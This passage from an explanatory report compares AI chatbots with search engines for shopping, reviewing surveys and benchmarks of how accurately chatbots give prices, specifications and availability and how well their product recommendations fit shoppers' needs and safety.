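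In practice, people don't seem to follow either plan. Thienpont (2026), in *Why Consumers Choose an AI Chatbot over a Search Engine*, reports a September 2025 survey of 1,500 Americans by the consultancy Bain. In the survey, 56% said they mostly or always used search engines, and 16% said the same of chatbots. The figure for search engines was 76% among baby boomers but 42% among both millennials and Generation Z. The most common reason for choosing a chatbot, given by 53%, was to make sense of a complex topic, which fits the advice to explore with one. But 45% chose chatbots for quick factual questions, the same share as for brainstorming.

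The survey covered online searches in general, so shoppers may behave differently. Bain also sells advice to companies worried about such changes, which its article predicts will "redefine marketing".

### Three meanings of "replace"

Search engines and chatbots have become hard to tell apart. Chatbots run web searches, and Google lets people continue from an AI Overview into a conversation in AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* reports that some overviews now expand automatically and push the ordinary links far down the page. Google says it expands them for topics where its systems find this most useful. In Bain's survey, 46% of people used AI overviews, and 70% said most of their searches ended without a click. People who ask whether chatbots can replace search engines may therefore mean any of three things.

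Replacing a search engine may mean replacing the index and ranking system that finds pages. Shah and Bender opposed this when Metzler and colleagues proposed it, but they don't object to every use of language models in search. For example, they see little harm in a model that rewrites a query to find more pages, because people can still open the pages themselves. Consumer Reports' advice to shoppers doesn't depend on which system finds the pages.

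Shah and Bender mainly object to replacing the list of links with a written answer, whoever runs the system. Bender (2024) therefore extended the criticism to Google's AI Overviews in *Information Access as a Public Good*. OpenAI presents the change as a benefit. People who recommend using both tools mostly accept it while a shopper is exploring, but want the shopper to open other pages before paying.

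Third, a chatbot could replace the shopper's own comparison, so that the shopper buys whatever it ranks first. Shah and Bender oppose this, and so does Consumer Reports, whose chief data officer, Suman Veeramalla, says that AI can inform a decision but "cannot make it for you". OpenAI comes closest to defending it when it promises to save shoppers the work of comparing. The objection is awkward for product testers, because a "Don't Buy" label also does the comparing for the shopper. Their real complaint is that a chatbot ranks products without having tested them.

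### The questions that divide them

These views differ on six questions, and evidence can help answer all of them. A fair test would compare chatbots with what shoppers actually accomplish using search engines and forums, including shoppers who give up early.

If chatbots gave prices, specifications and stock as accurately as shops and manufacturers do, shoppers would have little reason to check them, and the case for relying on a chatbot alone would be much stronger. If chatbots drew up good shortlists but often got details wrong, that would favour using both. If their errors were serious enough to spoil the shortlist, that would favour starting with search.

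The best evidence for chatbots would be that their users end up with products that suit them better, or score higher in tests, than the products people find by searching. If chatbots regularly missed the products that testers and owners rate highest, that would favor search and forums. Shoppers would have a reason to use both if chatbots chose well only after they had read enough to state their needs.

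Shah and Bender's case would be weaker if citations reliably led to independent pages that supported the chatbot's claims. If the links often led to sales copy, or to pages that didn't support the claims, shoppers would do better to find and read sources themselves. If the citations were accurate but covered only part of the evidence, that would favour using a chatbot first and then searching more widely.

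The advice to use both tools depends heavily on whether shoppers notice errors. It works if they check the facts that matter and catch the mistakes. If they rarely check, even after a warning, using both amounts to trusting the chatbot, which is sensible only if the chatbot is seldom wrong. Search would have the advantage if seeing several sources side by side helped people spot more errors.

**Who can influence the answer?** The case for chatbots would be weaker if sellers could push a product into their recommendations more easily than to the top of search results, and stronger if it were harder. If different tricks worked on each, consumers would have good reason to consult both, because a seller would have to manipulate each one separately.

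Chatbots could replace review sites and forums if they gave equally good advice about new products that nobody had tested or discussed there. If their advice got worse without those sites, someone would still have to test products and write about them, whichever tool shoppers preferred. Using both would help only if shoppers' visits, or payments from the chatbot companies, kept the sites going.

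## How often chatbots get prices, specifications and availability right

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a quiet cordless vacuum may get a dozen product facts in one answer, including prices, noise levels and which shops stock each model. The more often such facts are wrong, the more the shopper has to check. News reports have put the error rate as low as 15% and as high as 86%. Both figures come from the same study, so the rate depends heavily on what the testers counted.

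### Grading a complete answer

The most detailed benchmark for shopping facts is the AI Consumer Index, which Mercor released in December 2025. It scores AI systems on a fixed set of tasks so that they can be compared. Mercor sells training data to AI developers, so it stands to gain from showing that models fall short. Its chief executive wrote in *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025) that models "routinely fail on consumer tasks".

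*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) describes 400 tasks that Mercor keeps hidden so that developers can't train their models on them. A hundred are about shopping, and the rest are about food, gaming and DIY. Personal shoppers, stylists and magazine editors helped write the shopping tasks, which include finding a gift, a replacement part that fits, or a shop that stocks a certain item. In late November 2025, Mercor gave every task to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, eight times each, with web search on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten, marked all the answers.

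It marked them against a list of criteria that an expert had written for the task. At least one criterion is a "hurdle" that covers the main thing the shopper asked for, and an answer that fails it scores zero for the whole task. Otherwise, the answer earns a point for each criterion it meets. For about three-quarters of the shopping criteria, the grader also checks whether the answer's web sources support the claim, and deducts a point if they don't. The score is the total divided by the number of criteria.

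One of Mercor's published practice tasks comes from a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, whose brother's computer has broken. He wants two laptops that can run the game *Total War: WARHAMMER 2* without lag and cost no more than 800 Canadian dollars. The rubric has nine criteria, and the price limit is the hurdle criterion.

Suppose a model names two laptops and cites pages that confirm both prices and what it writes about the processors, memory, Windows version and graphics software. It gets six points for these. One laptop has only 256 GB of storage, half of what the concierge asked for, so the model gets no point for storage. It loses one point for a graphics-card rating that none of the pages support and another for a purchase link that doesn't work. The final score is (6 − 2) / 9, or 44%.

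If the model had left out the rating and the link, it would have scored 6/9, or 67%. This scoring penalizes a made-up fact more than a missing one, which seems right for shopping, because people can see when a price is missing but not when it is invented. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the facts were right.

OpenAI's o3 Pro had the best shopping score, 45.4%, but its margin over GPT-5.1 and o3 was too small to mean anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 15.7%, so it evidently didn't favour its own answers. The best score for food was much higher, at 70.1%, though the food tasks had no penalty for ungrounded claims. The shopping scores also include easy criteria, such as naming as many products as the shopper asked for. On prices, product features and links, the models did far worse:

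| Model | Shopping overall | Prices | Product or shop features | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 45.4% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.7% | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.5% | 12% | 20% | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1% | −28% | −25% | −54% |

GPT-5.1 had the best price score of the ten models, at 23%. The score is the share of price criteria that a model met with a supported claim, minus the share it met only with an unsupported one. The two shares can't add up to more than 100%, so GPT-5.1 met between 23% and about 62% of the price criteria with supported claims. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives at most 36%.

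An ungrounded price may still be correct. The model may have found it on a page that Mercor's software failed to read, and Mercor noticed a small number of such errors. The marking was also strict, because a model that recommended three products lost the point for the whole criterion if one price lacked support. Mercor added a sentence to each shopping request asking for prices and links, because models often left them out. This made the rubric fairer, but it also pushed models to supply figures they might not have had.

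Mercor tested the models through their developer APIs, not the apps that shoppers use. If Profound is right that ChatGPT's app now takes most of its recommended products from feeds, the index's price scores may be a poor guide to how accurate the app's prices are.

Mercor has not published shopping scores for newer models either. Its *APEX Benchmarks* page lists late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but the tests it runs on each new model cover professional work and software. The test on the page closest to shopping is BrowseComp, which measures whether a model can find obscure information on the web. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 95.4% of the original questions and 67.7% in a version to which Mercor added its own questions. Newer models are good at finding pages, which should help with prices, but a model can find the right page and still copy the price of the wrong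 version of a product.

### Prices

The newest figures come from a September 2026 study by Product.ai, reported in The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). Product.ai is a startup that checks product claims against evidence, so it stands to benefit if people doubt chatbots. It wrote 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuums, asked each one five times on the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 8,794 responses.

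Product.ai could check the price in 913 of the answers, and 85% of those matched the current listed price. The other 137 or so were wrong by a median of $300. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". This suggests that a wrong price is more likely to come from another version of the product or an expired offer than from garbling the right price. A laptop with more storage or a mattress one size up can easily cost $300 more.

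A shopper who is quoted too low a price will find out by checkout, but an error in the other direction can go unnoticed. If a chatbot has a price of $700 for a $400 vacuum, it will leave the vacuum out of a list for someone with $500 to spend, and that person has no reason to look it up.

In the same study, Product.ai found that 86% of its questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, such as contradictory prices or specifications. Cawley, writing for the technology site Tech.co, told readers that chatbots are wrong about shopping 86% of the time, but a question could count as a conflict even if most of its answers were correct. Each question had about 40 answers, from eight versions of the chatbots. If one version kept giving last month's price and the other seven were right, the question would count as a conflict although about 35 of the 40 answers were correct.

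Even a modest error rate produces conflicts on most questions when there are eight versions to compare. If each version independently has a 15% chance of getting a fact wrong, the chance that all eight get it right is 0.85⁸, or 27%, so about 73% of questions would have at least one version in error. Product.ai found conflicts on 75% of plain factual questions. The closeness of the two figures is partly luck, because real answers contain several facts and chatbots can share a mistake. The share was 97% for questions that asked for a comparison of two products, because those answers contain more facts to disagree about.

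Chatbots can also give conflicting prices that are both right. BeSeenByAI, which sells services to companies that want chatbots to cite them, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what various brands cost and checked all 38 apparent conflicts by hand. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), only ten involved a wrong price for the right company. Six involved another business with the same name. In 17, the chatbots had given prices for different plans or billing periods, and the other five weren't real conflicts.

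Most of these brands seem to have sold software subscriptions, whose plans and billing periods cause more confusion than the price of a vacuum cleaner would. BeSeenByAI chose 136 websites on which its automated reader had found no price, but 78.5% of the chatbots' responses stated one anyway. Some of those prices may have been right, since about a third of the answers didn't cite the brand's own site and many relied on review and comparison sites instead. Where a price was clearly visible, the chatbots disagreed only about one-sixth as often. Shoppers therefore have more reason to trust a chatbot's price for a product when its maker or shop displays the price openly.

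Product.ai also reported how often each service made "costly errors". Among the paid versions, the rate was 14% for Perplexity, 17% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The free versions of Claude and Gemini had rates of 44% and 56%. The News International doesn't explain what counts as a costly error. Most of these rates are higher than the 15% of prices that were wrong, so the term must cover more than wrong prices, or the rates must be calculated from a different total. Without a definition, the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

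The gap between free and paid versions matters because 97% of consumers use only free versions of AI products, according to a Bain estimate cited in *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*. Perplexity rejected Product.ai's criticism and said it focuses on accuracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't respond.

### Specifications and availability

A chatbot can often find a product's specifications in text that stays the same for years, but whether the product is in stock can change within the hour. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) describes a January test of ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The company took each chatbot through a five-step conversation about each of 100 products. The tester asked whether the product was a good choice, what its exact name was, what it contained, whether a shop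 could deliver it by a certain date, and how to buy it.

The delivery step failed 52.7% of the time. Each answer had to include the retailer, stock status, price and a shipping estimate, and an error in any of them could presumably count as a failure. A person using a search engine might also have struggled, because many shops don't show a delivery date until the customer has entered an address.

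Overall, 71.8% of the steps did not meet Smarter Sorting's standard of "product truth", which requires an answer to be accurate, complete and in line with regulations. Half of the products came from categories where regulations matter, and in one step the chatbots had to list all the ingredients and identify any that might irritate the skin or cause allergies. Smarter Sorting sells data about ingredients, so it was testing the chatbots on its own speciality. Someone buying a vacuum would not need most of this information and would care more about the most common error, confusing one variant of a product with another, such as a different size or edition.

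Chatbots with structured data from merchants, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, did much better overall than those that relied mainly on reading web pages. Claude lacked such data but still came second for getting product attributes right. A good model can apparently get specifications right from ordinary text, but it needs a connection to the shop to get stock and delivery right. OpenAI extended its merchant connections in March 2026, two months after Smarter Sorting's test, so ChatGPT has probably become more accurate about availability since then, though the test can't show by how much.

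### Getting several facts right at once

Shoppers usually need several prices, such as those of five vacuums they are comparing, and one mistake can put the wrong vacuum at the top of the list. If each price has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 72% for two prices, 44% for five (0.85⁵) and 20% for ten. To get all five right 95% of the time, a chatbot would need to get each one right about 99% of the time.

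The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes errors are independent. If all five prices come from one shop's outdated feed, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that all five are right will be higher than 44%. Smarter Sorting found that about 40% of the steps with a failure had several kinds of error, which suggests that mistakes do cluster. If the five prices were always either all correct or all wrong, the chance would be 85%.

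Small error rates also add up in a test of simpler facts. Searchable, another company that helps businesses appear in chatbots' answers, put more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. 365 Retail reports that only one answer in 16 was false, yet the chatbots gave at least one false fact about 64% of the retailers. If errors were independent, about 16 answers per retailer would be enough to produce that result. The questions covered facts such as addresses and websites, not products, but a shopper could still end up on the wrong site. About one in 15 of the web addresses was dead or belonged to a lookalike or another business.

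The newest models are also less reliable over many answers than their accuracy on a single answer suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

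They count how many sets of four tries contain no mistake. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and only five of them avoid the failed one, so the chance of four right answers is 33%. They multiply the results for the four variants to get the group's score.

These percentages don't estimate how often chatbots answer shopping questions correctly. The models had no web search, none of the questions was about what to buy, and Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a chatbot seldom needs that skill to find a product's price.

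The study is more useful for checking estimates made by multiplying probabilities. If failures on the four variants had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4%, slightly below its actual score of 80.5%. Such estimates could be further off in shopping, because several answers can draw on the same bad source.

Roughly half of the shortfall in these scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a chatbot the same question again may therefore expose an inconsistent answer, but it won't expose a mistake the chatbot makes every time.

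### Questions about money and rights

Which? has tested chatbots twice on questions that consumers ask, though few of the questions were about products. In September 2025, it asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Perplexity scored highest with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews with 70%, Gemini with 69%, Copilot with 68%, ChatGPT with 64% and Meta AI with 55%. The score for AI Overviews is based on only 28 questions, because Google didn't show an overview for the others.

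Each score combines accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and what Which? calls ethical responsibility, such as whether an answer about health tells people to see a doctor. A tool could get every fact right and still lose marks for omitting a warning, so ChatGPT's score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were false. Individual mistakes are easier to interpret. When Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. A shopper who types the wrong model number could be misled in the same way.

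In 2026, Which? gave the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance and published separate marks for accuracy, which ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Each answer was marked out of 20 and the marks were averaged, so these scores, too, are not the percentage of facts that were correct. The question closest to shopping was about the best savings rates on the market. ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three failed to find the best rates.

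Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on had given different results. ChatGPT and Perplexity each scored 60% overall in this test, down from 64% and 71% respectively the year before, but the questions were different, so the fall doesn't show that either had got worse. The savings question is still a useful warning for shoppers, because a chatbot needs that day's rates from across the whole market to name the best one, and it needs similarly complete and current information to find the lowest price for a vacuum.

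### The missing comparison with search

None of these studies put the same questions to people using an ordinary search engine, so they measure how often chatbots are wrong but not whether they are wrong more often than people who search. Spatharioti and colleagues did compare the two, but they studied choices between cars and used GPT-3.5, which is long outdated.

A chatbot is unlikely to give more accurate prices than a careful searcher. Product.ai counted an answer as right if it matched the current listed price, so a person who opens the shop's page and copies the number will nearly always be right. But people who search also take prices from snippets, buying guides and the product strip above the links, which can be out of date too. Productrise's comparison of Google's AI Mode with its ordinary search also covered prices. Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive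 than Google Shopping* (2026) reports that, for products that appeared in both, prices differed 38.1% of the time and AI Mode's were 21.6% higher on average. Different sellers may explain much of this, and a difference doesn't show which price was wrong, if either was. Still, someone who relied on one display often missed a lower price in the other.

Prices in physical shops aren't always right either. Smarter Sorting cites a *Guardian* investigation of American dollar stores, in which an inspection in North Carolina found that 69 of 300 items (23%) cost more at the till than on the shelf. One inspection can't represent all shops, and a customer can at least complain to the cashier, but the finding suggests that chatbots shouldn't be held to a standard of perfect accuracy.

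People also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each of their groups to four people, who had only pen and paper or a plain notepad and got 90.8% right on average. The researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer, so this figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy. Shoppers who copy specifications from several websites presumably make some mistakes too. Their error rate is the figure most needed for a fair comparison with chatbots, because nothing at the checkout reveals a wrong specification.

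In 2025, Which? criticised ChatGPT and Perplexity for listing tax-refund companies, some of which charge high fees, alongside the free government service. But it also noted that it had found adverts for similarly dubious services around ordinary search results. Its 2026 article advises people to treat chatbots' answers with the same scepticism as search results.

Researchers could fill this gap by giving Product.ai's 220 questions to two groups of shoppers, one using a chatbot and the other a search engine, and counting both wrong and blank answers. By Product.ai's figures, a shopper who asked a chatbot for five prices would get about four right but wouldn't know which one was wrong, while a shopper who looked up two prices in the shops and then gave up would have two right and three blank.

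## Whether the recommended products meet the shopper's needs

A chatbot can get every price and specification right and still recommend the wrong product. It also has to infer needs that the shopper hasn't stated, find products that meet all the shopper's needs at once, and leave out or warn about anything unsafe. For example, someone who wants a rice cooker for a family of three or four needs a capacity of about three litres, but few shoppers would specify that.

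The rice cooker example comes from *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. *ShoppingComp* tests all three abilities and compares chatbots with people.

### Chatbots against human experts

ShoppingComp has 145 tasks, mostly about electronics, beauty products and home goods. Thirty-five experts spent more than 1,000 hours on it, and 15 annotators spent another 3,000. Experts wrote 42 of the requests, and language models drafted 55 from the specifications of real products. The other 48 contain a safety trap.

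One request comes from a gamer who streams, edits video and wants to connect a PlayStation, a PC and a MacBook to a single monitor on a desk 60 cm deep. The gamer never mentions refresh rates but complains about blur during quick turns, so the rubric requires a refresh rate of at least 144 Hz when the monitor is connected to the PC.

For each request, the team gathered candidate products from AI agents that searched the web, from experts' own lists and from a search for similar items. Annotators then checked the candidates against the rubric and recorded their evidence, such as an official specification or a trusted review. For one request about a gaming mouse, only 3 of the 34 candidates met every requirement.

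Suppose a chatbot recommends five mice in response to that request, two of which are on the list of three. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that are correct, is 2/5, or 40%. Its recall, the share of the correct products that it found, is 2/3, or 67%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 50% here. A chatbot that named every mouse on the market would have perfect recall, but its F1 score would be close to zero because its precision would be so low.

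| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safety tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 77.1% |
| Annotators | 39.4% | 20.8% | 27.3% | 60.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, had an F1 score of 17.76%, while the experts, who took longer, scored 30.02%. The whole gap comes from precision. GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the correct products than the experts did, but for each correct product it named roughly six incorrect ones, while the experts named fewer than two. Most shoppers want one monitor, so the experts' short lists would probably serve them better. The researchers had told the models to find every product that strictly met the request, which may have encouraged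 long answers.

The annotators, whose F1 score was 27.25%, better represent an ordinary careful shopper. Comparing chatbots with them is fairly close to testing chatbots against people who search for themselves. However, the people in the comparison seem to have come from the same teams that built the benchmark, so they would have had a good idea of how strictly to interpret its requests.

These scores also don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because Tou and colleagues deliberately kept the test hard. They removed near-duplicates, easy requests that most of the tested systems had solved, and requests with more than ten suitable products, which would rule out a request for any decent kettle under £40.

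That filter also makes the gap between people and chatbots look wider, because it removed requests that were easy for the chatbots, not those that were easy for people. In an extreme case, a chatbot and a person might each solve 80 of 100 requests, with unrelated mistakes. If the researchers dropped the 80 that the chatbot solved, it would score zero on the remaining 20, while the person would still solve about 16. The real filter was milder, and nobody has published results for the discarded requests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

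GPT-5.2 usually understood what the shopper wanted, scoring 88.2% for identifying the needs in each request, against 97.9% for the experts. But the products it recommended met only 52% of the criteria on average, compared with 68% for the experts' choices. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed whether the products met the criteria, and its judgments matched those of human markers on 81% of criteria. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though two other models used as markers ranked the systems in the same order.

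Tou and colleagues attribute much of the problem to requirements that the shopper only implies. Their figures suggest that the difficulty of checking each product against the full list of requirements matters at least as much. Without web tools, GPT-5.2's recall fell from 26.0% to 16.0%, but its precision fell only from 13.5% to 12.1%. Searching the web helped it find more candidates but did little to help it reject bad ones. This weakens the argument that a chatbot will choose better simply because it reads more pages than a person can.

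### Unsafe recommendations

In the safety tasks, the shopper describes a plan without noticing the danger in it. One shopper wants a microwave that can also steam and bake, and says they usually cook in glass trays and stainless-steel pans. Metal can cause violent sparks in a microwave, so a good answer has to include a warning. GPT-5 warned that metal pans were for the oven and grill modes only. ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that reads many web pages before it writes a report, praised a Panasonic combination oven for keeping baking trays steady and didn't mention the risk.

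GPT-5.2 passed an average of 17 of the 48 safety tasks (35.42%), while the annotators passed 29 and the experts passed 37 (77.08%). People who had worked on the benchmark probably knew to look for its traps, but a real shopper would not. Extra browsing made little difference for the chatbots, as Deep Research did barely better than GPT-5, which passed 36.67%.

A search engine might not have protected this shopper either. A list of combination ovens that fit a 45 cm worktop does not include information about pans, and most people see the manual only after they have paid. The chatbot's advantage is that the shopper has told it about the pans, so it can warn them if the pans are unsuitable. In most of these tasks, it gave no such warning.

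### OpenAI's measure of product accuracy

In November 2025, OpenAI scored its shopping research feature on "product accuracy", the share of products in each response that meet the shopper's requirements. This measure is close to precision, but OpenAI reported nothing equivalent to recall. A response that names one adequate vacuum and omits three better ones would score 100%.

Ordinary ChatGPT search scored 37%, but press reports disagree on the score for the new shopping research feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* reports 64% for the feature and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, a general-purpose model. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Adds Shopping Research For Product Discovery* reports 52% for the feature.

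The higher figure is more likely to be right. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches “Personal Shopping Assistant” Research Tool Inside ChatGPT*, the feature beat GPT-5-Thinking, the smaller GPT-5-Thinking-mini and ChatGPT search. If it had scored 52%, it couldn't have beaten a model that scored 56%. Search Engine Journal may have reported GPT-5-Thinking-mini's score by mistake, but that is a guess, and the conflict is unresolved.

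In a guide to five products, 64% would mean that about three met the shopper's requirements and about two did not. With ordinary ChatGPT search, about two would meet them. That is a real gain on requests that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, but the comparison may be out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI's help page for shopping research was titled *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, which suggests that the company may have merged shopping research with ordinary search.

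### Needs the shopper doesn't state

The gamer's request for a monitor is more than 200 words long, but the median request that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected from real shoppers had eight words. A chatbot has to learn the shopper's other needs from hints, from what it already knows about the person, or by asking.

In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) tested these skills with 662 tasks in a simulated shop. The three work for Shopee, an online marketplace, and stocked the shop with 3.7 million real Amazon products, mostly electronics and related goods. The opening request contains some of the requirements, a customer profile contains others, and a scripted shopper reveals the rest only if the model asks about them. The model can take up to 100 steps and must then recommend exactly one product.

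Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.1% of its recommendations correct. GPT-5.4 got 47.0% right, up from 39.6% for GPT-5. The seven models averaged 51.8% when a request had at most one implied requirement, but only 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect.

This partly supports OpenAI's case for shopping by chatbot, since the models seem to handle long lists of explicit demands. But shoppers benefit only if they write the list. The models did worst on short requests full of hints, which a good shop assistant would handle easily.

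Clarifying questions helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 asked them in every task, usually near the start, while Opus 4.6 asked them in at most a fifth of its tasks. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the opening request, but only about 70% of those that were in the shopper's profile or revealed only when the model asked. Opus 4.6 met about the same share of this second group. Almost all the models read the profile, so the difficulty was in using the information. A real shopper might volunteer more than the scripted one did, or object to a poor suggestion, which would give the model another chance.

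GPT-5.4 met 81% of all requirements, with about ten per task, and chose correctly in 47% of tasks. If its misses had been spread at random, it would have met all ten requirements in only about 12% of tasks (0.81¹⁰), so the misses must have been concentrated in certain tasks. This is somewhat reassuring for shoppers, because a chatbot that meets one need has probably met the others too.

The models were worst at meeting requirements that depended on what owners had written in reviews, such as whether a wireless charger works with the phone lying down. They met between 34% and 67% of these requirements, depending on the model. Du and colleagues examined 104 failures in which the model had retrieved some reviews of the product it recommended, and found supporting evidence in only 28 of those cases. The models often read a few reviews and missed the relevant ones, although a program could in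 theory read all 4,000 reviews of a vacuum.

### Newer models and personal context

OpenAI's own testing suggests that newer models are better at consumer tasks in general. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the company's models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 tasks such as managing money, moving home and finding childcare. People who had done each task several times themselves wrote the requests and rubrics, and let the models read their past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

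Scores have risen since GPT-5.2, but "Incorrect information or recommendation" was the type of failure that changed least from model to model. OpenAI attributes the gains to better training in using computers, browsers and connected apps, so a higher score may mean that a model fills in more forms correctly, not that it picks better products. GPT-6 Astra was also more likely to report that it couldn't find or verify something. This counts as a failure under the rubric, but a shopper should prefer it to a confident guess.

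Only a small part of LifeVal concerns shopping. OpenAI aimed to collect tasks in proportion to what Americans said they would pay for help with them, and purchases made up about 5% of the total. If the final set kept that proportion, about eight of its 169 tasks involve buying something.

LifeVal provides more evidence on memory, which OpenAI promotes as a way to personalise shopping advice. The model met only a third of the criteria that depended on the person's past conversations. It met 55.8% of the criteria that depended on background notes supplied with the task, but the figure fell to 41.5% when the researchers moved facts from those notes into old conversations.

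Yang and colleagues also inspected the criteria that supposedly depended on past conversations and that the model always met. In every case, the model could have found the information elsewhere or guessed it from a conversation's title. The model often searched past conversations by keyword, which works badly if the shopper originally used different words. If a shopper told ChatGPT about their thin walls last spring, it would help to mention them again when asking for a quiet vacuum.

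### Outdated products

Few shoppers think to ask for the current version of a product. *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past*, an article from the technology site The Verge that Digitpatrox reposted, shows what can happen when they don't. In late 2025, a reviewer asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot for a good Android smartwatch to use with a Nothing CMF Phone 1.

ChatGPT's shopping research asked what mattered most, showed about a dozen watches to rate and, after roughly ten minutes, ranked Garmin's Vivoactive 5 first, although the newer Vivoactive 6 had more storage and better GPS. Gemini's comparison chart included three watches from 2022 and 2023, one of them a Pixel Watch 2, which was two generations behind the latest. Perplexity suggested the new Pixel Watch 4 but also a Samsung watch from 2021. Copilot immediately found the CMF Watch Pro 2, which Nothing designed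 to go with that phone, but overlooked its successor.

The reviewer acknowledged that an older watch may be the right choice for someone who wants to save money, but a shopper who doesn't know about the newer one can't decide whether the saving is worth it. When the reviewer asked for the best "current" watches, all four chatbots found the CMF Watch Pro 3, though they still suggested old models too. A shopper would add the word "current" only if they already suspected that the chatbots were leaving out newer watches.

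This was one person with one request, the chatbots have changed since, and The Verge publishes buying guides that compete with them. Still, Consumer Reports had a similar problem when ChatGPT recommended a Cadillac that was no longer in production. The reviewer's suggested explanation, that older watches have more reviews, would also apply to newer chatbots. It would apply to search results too, but a person who opens a good review will usually learn what has changed since the previous version.

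### Products that have to work together

Some purchases involve several products that must suit each other as well as the shopper. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested 11 models on 291 tasks of this kind, such as choosing accessories for a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. Each task came with a budget and five or six coupons, some of which the shopper could not use together.

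The researchers built every task around a basket that met the request, so that a solution existed, but they accepted any other basket that also met it. This avoids a weakness of ShoppingComp, which marks a suitable product wrong if the annotators missed it.

GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did best, completing 61.2% of the tasks. It chose suitable items 83.8% of the time and got the budget and coupons right at the same rate. It explained its choices well 92.4% of the time and reported prices and totals accurately 90.4% of the time. Multiplying these four rates gives 59%, close to the actual result, so a model can be fairly reliable at every step and still fail nearly two in five tasks.

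For a shopper without coupons, the 83.8% figure is more relevant. It fell to 64.9% when the same model answered without extended reasoning. A newer version can also do worse than an older one. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.8 chose suitable items in 71.1% of tasks, compared with 77.7% for Opus 4.6.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best chatbots of December 2026 may well do better. But the pattern in the results seems likely to persist in newer models, because a recommendation that must meet ten requirements can fail on any one of them.

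### Recommendations that shoppers reject or regret

A benchmark only approximates what a shopper wants, so shoppers' own verdicts should be a useful check. In *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Scripps News, November), Broderick (2026) reported that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. It is unclear who produced that figure, how, or what they counted as a rejection, so it deserves little weight.

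Even a chatbot that suggested only suitable products would have a high rejection rate. A shopper who buys one of three suggested vacuums has rejected 67% of the suggestions, or 80% if there were five. People who use search engines reject far more, since they pass over most of the links and products on every page they see.

Regret after a purchase would be a better measure. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a SmartCustomer survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice. People also regret purchases they researched on Google and Reddit, so the comparison should be between the rates of regret in the two groups.

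## Whether the cited sources support the advice, and how much the advice varies

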